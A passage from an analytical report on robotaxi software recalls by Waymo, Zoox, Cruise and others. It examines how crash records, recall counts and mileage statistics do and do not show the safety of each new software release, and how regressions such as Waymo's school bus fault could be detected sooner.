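Companies also differ in how they group incidents into recalls. Waymo covered 16 collisions with gates and chains in one recall, and Zoox covered 62 lane crossings with several causes in one recall. Waymo later filed two recalls on the same day in November 2026. Published recall counts can also be wrong. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) calls the June freeway recall Waymo's fourth in 28 months, but it was the sixth.

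The number of vehicles is no measure of harm either, and the same Waymo cars appear in several rows.

The failure types assigned to a recall depend on how much the company explains. Waymo's school bus recall is assigned two types because the company described how its software's predictions triggered an older rule. If Waymo had written only that its cars passed stopped buses, outsiders could not have classified the cause. Even a completed cause field may not help, since Avride and Zoox sometimes used it to restate the defect.

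Shared start dates can mislead in the same way. Zoox's driveway and fallen-rider recalls have the same start date (1 August 2024), although the two faults seem unrelated. Several of Waymo's filings also share a start date.

Reporting duties also differ between companies. Zoox had to tell NHTSA about the smoke incident, even though there was no crash, because its robotaxis operate under a federal exemption programme that required a report. A company using ordinary cars might not have had to report the same event. Cruise's 2024 settlement with NHTSA required it to report miles driven, fleet size, important software updates and traffic violations. Comparisons would be much fairer if every developer reported the same information.

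### Shared difficulties and visible failures

The same failure types could recur because certain situations are hard for driving software, or because regulators mostly hear about certain kinds of event. The dates in the table suggest that the second explanation matters a great deal. All 11 automated-driving recalls through May 2025 followed collisions, but only two of the eight since December 2025 did.

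Those six include every conflict between rules and every failure to recognise a temporary road layout. A table made in the summer of 2025 would have contained neither type, but at least one of the problems already existed. NHTSA's 2024 investigation of Waymo covered cars entering construction zones, and no recall addressed that problem until 2026.

Crashes are easier for NHTSA to find because companies must report many of them. Crash reports prompted its investigations of braking at Cruise and Zoox and of lane changes at Avride. If a robotaxi braked just as hard on an empty road, there would be no crash report. The reporting rule also misses some collisions, including one of the four that NHTSA attributed to Zoox's braking.

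When a failure doesn't cause a crash, outsiders need another way to detect it. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report of one incident, and cameras on Austin's buses supplied many more. No comparable cameras record robotaxis cutting off cyclists. Regulators' priorities also affect what they find. Smart Cities Dive reported that NHTSA collected braking data from five other operators while investigating Cruise, making similar faults at those companies easier to discover. Zoox recalled its software because smoke may confuse its robotaxis, soon after NHTSA had called for better responses in emergencies (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

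Visible failures don't always lead to a recall. Stalled Cruise cars blocked streets, but NHTSA found no crashes or injuries in the incidents it reviewed, and Cruise's recall covered only the braking. A serious event may also be missing from the table. The Straits Times reported that a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and that NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

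The best evidence that the companies share a technical difficulty comes from details that witnesses could not see. Someone watching a rear-end collision could not tell that the car had wrongly predicted the path of the motorcycle behind it, but Cruise and Zoox both described this kind of error. Both companies' cars also lost track of a person on the ground right beside them, where sensors can have a poor view.

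This evidence is not fully independent, because the companies diagnosed their own faults and could read each other's filings before writing their own. But Zoox had a strong reason to avoid repeating Cruise's failure, and its cars still had a related weakness 19 months later. A shared difficulty is therefore a more likely explanation than coincidentally similar wording.

The companies face the same hard problems, which is a good explanation for why these particular errors appear at more than one of them. A wrong prediction is more likely than a conflict between rules to end in a crash that NHTSA hears about, so wrong predictions are not necessarily twice as common.

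Regulators could test this directly by having each developer run its current release through the same situations, such as a dummy lying beside a stopped car, a motorcycle passing between lanes, a choice between blocking an intersection and crossing a line, and a work zone missing from the map. The tests would need to count wrong decisions even when the vehicle hit nothing.

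## What a safety record says about the next version

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. By mid-September most of them were running a new release that sometimes let them drive past stopped school buses, and they had driven none of those miles on that release. Waymo updates its software every few weeks, so the version on the road never has a long record of its own. Anyone judging it has to decide how much of the older record still applies.

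High mileage can also raise suspicion. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, it cited Waymo's mileage as a reason to think similar incidents had probably happened before.

### Waymo's published crash comparisons

Waymo maintains a public comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. The comparison counts every crash with a reported injury, regardless of fault. Waymo takes the human figure from police reports, raises it to account for unreported injury crashes, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

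Researchers at Waymo developed the method in peer-reviewed studies. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles had found an injury crash rate 80 per cent below the human benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population.

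The newest outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, and has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard, and 14 of those had a known injury.

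| Comparison | Miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60 to 75%) |
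| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68 to 89%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, which gives a Poisson interval of 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The gap between Waymo and human drivers is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the gap in injuries exists because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage data, because other companies publish little or none. They left out crashes on private property and contact with parking gate arms, so their study would miss many of the collisions behind Waymo's recall over gates and chains.

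Neither comparison separates results by software release. Teoh and colleagues divide theirs by calendar year, which is coarser. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the fall could be due to chance.

Waymo's safety record pools all its driverless miles since the service began. Waymo correctly notes that most of them are recent. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total through September 2025, and the cars have driven more than half of their miles since then. Waymo defends pooling because smaller groups of miles give less certain results, and because researchers who study automatic emergency braking also pool several manufacturers' systems. But most of the Waymo releases in the average are no longer in use,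 while a car may keep the same emergency braking software for years, so an average over those systems mostly describes cars still on the road.

### The case for carrying the record forward

An update leaves most of the car unchanged. A new prediction model, for example, does not alter the brakes, backup steering, airbags or lidar. Waymo's safety advantage also comes partly from qualities that an ordinary update is unlikely to remove. Teoh pointed out in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as he knows, don't speed.

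The results have also been fairly steady. Waymo's injury crash rate was 80 per cent below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles and 82 per cent below it at 271 million, after many releases and in more cities. If each update made the cars' overall safety unpredictable, the rate would probably have varied more. Teoh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion because their result agrees with earlier studies, including one of Google's test cars in 2017.

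Comparing two editions of Waymo's figures gives a rough check on recent software. The edition for March 2026 reported 220.6 million miles and 0.71 injury crashes per million (Waymo). If Waymo did not revise the older counts, its cars drove 50.7 million miles from April to June and had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million. The uncertainty interval for that rate is 0.35 to 0.77, so the spring software was probably about as safe on average as earlier versions, and possibly safer.

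Waymo also argues that good results on the road build confidence in the process it uses to approve releases. This is a better argument than one that treats the releases as one product, because a sound process can produce safe software even when much of the code changes. Engineers can turn each past collision into a test that every later release must pass.

The evidence that a company's release process is safe depends on how many releases it has issued, not on how many miles its vehicles have driven. Suppose a company has issued 40 releases and none has caused a serious regression. The chance of one in the next release could still be as high as 7 per cent. If one of the 40 had caused a serious regression, the chance could be as high as about 11 per cent. Driving another 100 million miles on the same release would not change either figure.

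Waymo could show within weeks, with little need for the old record, that a new release crashes less often than human drivers do. Over 14 million miles, human drivers would have about 53 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, while Waymo's cars would have about nine at their average rate.

It is much harder to show that a release is as safe as the one before it. Waymo has had about three serious-injury crashes in its whole record. To rule out a higher rate, cars running a new release would have to drive about 270 million miles without one. At the pace of spring 2026, this would take 16 months, and Waymo would have replaced the release long before then.

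### What the average leaves out

Koopman made the objection most directly in January 2026, when he considered whether Waymo's school bus failures were new. If they were, he wrote, the earlier miles were "apparently" driven by different software and had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. If the failures were old, he wanted to know why Waymo had missed them or not fixed them.

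Waymo blamed the August release in its recall report, which supports the first possibility for at least some of the failures. Koopman's argument is convincing about school buses, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss Waymo's low rate of ordinary crashes, because nobody has shown that the August release made those crashes more common.

A reader replied to Koopman that fewer deaths and injuries overall might justify some worse behaviour in rare situations. That could be a good reason to keep the cars on the road while engineers repair a fault, but it doesn't help anyone predict which rare situation the next release will handle badly.

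A software fault can be dangerous without raising the average injury rate, so a good average is little evidence that such faults are absent. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's injury crash rate was apparently at its lowest. In the same three months, a flood carried off one of its cars, another hit a vehicle after a police officer had told it to stop, and its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo recalled its software for all three faults.

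Waymo restricts the comparison to surface streets, so it excludes freeway driving. Even a complete record of freeway crashes would have missed the problem in Phoenix. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report on the freeway pause, noted that federal data contained no Waymo crashes there related to freeway construction, although six cars had entered work zones in April. When California barred the cars from its freeways in November, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

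New cities also enter the record late. In September 2025, Waymo left Atlanta out of its combined results because its cars had driven too few miles there to support a comparison (Waymo, 2025). The exclusion is statistically sound, but it makes the average least informative about the places where the software is newest. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

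Waymo says that its internal tests and safety case, the structured argument that a system is ready for the road, establish whether a release is safe enough. It does not claim that its crash rates do. Waymo and Koopman therefore disagree less than it might seem, and mainly about how far the public should trust internal tests whose pass marks Waymo has not published.

### What seven weeks of crashes could reveal

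The August release was on most of the fleet for about seven weeks before Waymo began installing the hotfix. NHTSA estimated at the time that the cars drove two million miles a week, which comes to about 14 million miles. If they normally had 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, a little more than Waymo's published average, the expected number over those seven weeks would be 0.8 × 14, or about 11.

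If crashes are independent, as a Poisson distribution assumes, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, here about 3.3. Unchanged software could therefore easily have 8 crashes in one period and 14 in the next. The count would have to reach 18 before chance became an unlikely explanation, because unchanged software would have that many crashes or more only about 4 per cent of the time.

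If a fault added three injury crashes over the seven weeks, the total would reach 18 only about 19 per cent of the time, so a company that waited for that signal would usually miss the fault. It would catch a release that doubled the crash rate about 85 per cent of the time.

The assumption of two million miles a week is probably too low, since the published totals for September and December 2025 imply about 3.3 million, or 23 million in seven weeks. The expected number of crashes would then be about 19, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and three extra would be even harder to notice. Real crash counts also vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because rain or holiday traffic can raise the rate for a week and cars with the same software can make the same mistake one after another.

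Sorting crashes by type can make a fault easier to see. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, so about 5 of the 11 would normally be of this type. If a release braked too hard and doubled that number to 11, the result would be one that happens by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The total would rise only to about 17, which would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* similarly compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data from the company. But the mix can't show whether a fleet is safe overall, because it doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

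None of these methods would have detected the school bus fault, because they depend on extra crashes and the fault caused none.

### Counting encounters instead of miles

A record with no collisions puts an upper limit on the likely risk of one. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its chance in each trial, at 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no event in *n* trials, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> if the true chance in each trial is *p*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*.

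If each mile counts as a trial, 14 million miles without a school bus collision give an upper limit on the collision rate of one every 4.7 million miles. But a car driving at two in the morning has almost no chance of hitting a child beside a school bus, so adding night-time miles would lower the limit without making anyone safer.

The relevant trials are encounters with stopped school buses whose signals are active. Waymo's safety chief spoke of thousands of school bus encounters a week. If 2,000 a week met that description, seven weeks would give 14,000 encounters, and the upper limit on the collision rate would be about one in 4,700. That would still allow a collision roughly every 16 days.

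Including encounters from before the update would make a large difference here. Suppose the cars had encountered another 36,000 stopped buses in the previous school year without a collision. Adding those would lower the limit to about one in 17,000. But the August release changed how the cars behaved at these stops, so adding the older encounters would assume that the release had not changed the collision risk, which is what is in doubt.

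Even counting encounters may overstate the evidence for safety, because the car stayed where it was in most of them and the danger was concentrated in the few where it drove on. The Waymo report lists 13 of these, the 12 citations and one earlier event. The rule of three is slightly inaccurate for so few trials. The exact upper limit on the collision rate is about 21 per cent, so the clean record is consistent with anything from almost no risk to a collision in about one in five illegal passes.

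The true figure is probably much lower than 21 per cent, because the cars could still detect people and brake for them. But this reasoning rests on how the cars work, and the collision count adds little support. The calculation also assumes that Waymo knew of every illegal pass; if there were more, the limit would be lower. It assumes that each pass carried the same risk, too, but a pass while children are crossing is far more dangerous than one after they have left, so an average can mislead.

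The same arithmetic gives the size of test needed to find the fault before release. Thirteen violations in 14,000 encounters is about one in 1,100. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation, engineers would need about 3,200 varied encounters, in simulation or on the road. Repeating one simulated bus stop 3,200 times would not be enough, because the fault depended on the positions of the car and the bus.

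### How long known faults stayed on the road

The number of miles driven on a faulty release also depends on how quickly the company replaces it. This table gives the time from the first known event to the day every affected car had the fix.

| Fault | First known event | Fix on all affected cars | Days | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | 2 | None reported |
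| Zoox, driveway | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 9 | Service paused, then limited to slower roads |
| Zoox, fallen rider | May 2025 | May 2025 | 13 | Driverless service paused |
| Waymo, utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 | Map corrections from the first day |
| Tesla, false braking | 24 October 2021 | 12 November 2021 | 19 | Older version restored or features switched off |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 | None reported |
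| Cruise, left turn | 3 June 2022 | 6 July 2022 | 33 | Unprotected left turns disabled |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | None reported |
| Waymo, freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | Freeway limits, lifted once before the fix |
| Zoox, lane lines | 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 115 | Partial update in November |
| Waymo, police officer | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 | None reported |
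| Waymo, gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 753 | Gradual software improvements |
| Waymo, floods | 20 April 2026 | None reported | – | Weather and map limits |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 | None yet | – | Driverless freeway trips stopped after 39 days |

Seven of the 12 completed fixes took about a month or less. The slowest fix was for collisions with gates and chains. Those collisions were gentle, and it is reasonable to repair the most dangerous faults first. The time taken to fix the school bus fault is harder to justify that way, because the fault put children at risk and the cars kept operating near schools throughout.

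These delays are measured from the first event the company knew about, so they leave out the time before anyone noticed. Cruise fixed its bus fault in two days, but the fault had been in cars on the road for 70 days before the crash. The dates also show only when the cars had the new software, not whether it solved the problem. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after their fixes.

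The same delay exposes more people as a fleet grows. By March 2026 Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week (Waymo). At that rate, they would cover over 32 million miles in 56 days, more than four times the mileage in Waymo's first large comparison with human drivers.

A quick fix has the drawback of putting a version with almost no safety record on every car at once. After a large change, a company might do better to restrict the cars first and give itself time to test, as Zoox did after the driveway crash.

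### Which evidence to renew after a change

Averaging old and new miles requires deciding how much each old mile should count. Insurers face a similar problem when they price a policy for a customer with a short history, and they give the older or broader data a "credibility" weight.

Suppose a new release has 14 injury crashes in its first 14 million miles, a rate of 1.0 per million. If Waymo's older 271 million miles count in full, the combined rate is 0.69. It is 0.79 if each old mile counts for a tenth of a new one, and 1.0 if the old miles don't count at all. The right weight depends on what the engineers changed, so crash data alone can't settle it.

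| What changed | Evidence that mostly still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Map of a few streets | Driving everywhere else | Trips through those streets |
| Prediction model | Sensors, brakes and object detection | Every manoeuvre that uses a prediction, such as yielding, turning or following |
| One planning rule | Object detection and prediction | Situations where the rule applies, and any rule it can override |
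| Chip settings or compiler | Mechanical parts and maps | Start-up, timing and speed estimates |
| Sensors or main computer | Maps and remote assistance procedures | Detection range, reaction time and braking |
| A single end-to-end model | Mechanical parts and backup systems | Nearly all driving behaviour |
| New roads, same software | Driving on the old roads | Stopping distances, signs and hazards specific to the new roads |

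The August release belongs in the second row. A list of every feature that depended on the new prediction model would have included the older feature that clears the way for buses. The engineers would have known to repeat their school bus tests, even though nobody had changed the school bus rule.

As companies merge separate modules into larger models, less of the old safety record applies to the next version, because engineers have to retest more of the car's driving after each retraining.

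The time needed to gather evidence about a new version also depends on how often a situation arises. A fleet that drives four million miles a week constantly meets braking cars and busy intersections, so ordinary driving provides new evidence about them within days of an update. It may take months to meet enough fire scenes, towed vehicles or people lying beside the car, so engineers have to create those encounters themselves.

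Outside testers can do some of this work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a closed track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they examined, and it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. The result doesn't apply to Waymo's software, which has a far better record, but testers could repeat the same tests after every release, which is impossible with a 271-million-mile driving record.

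A company with a large fleet can also run a new release silently on cars that the old release is still driving, and record where the two would act differently. This method is limited because other road users never react to what the new release would have done. It would still have made the school bus fault easy to spot, because the old release would have kept the car stopped while the new one called for it to drive on. At 2,000 suitable encounters a week, the fleet would have collected the 3,200 it needed in less than two weeks.
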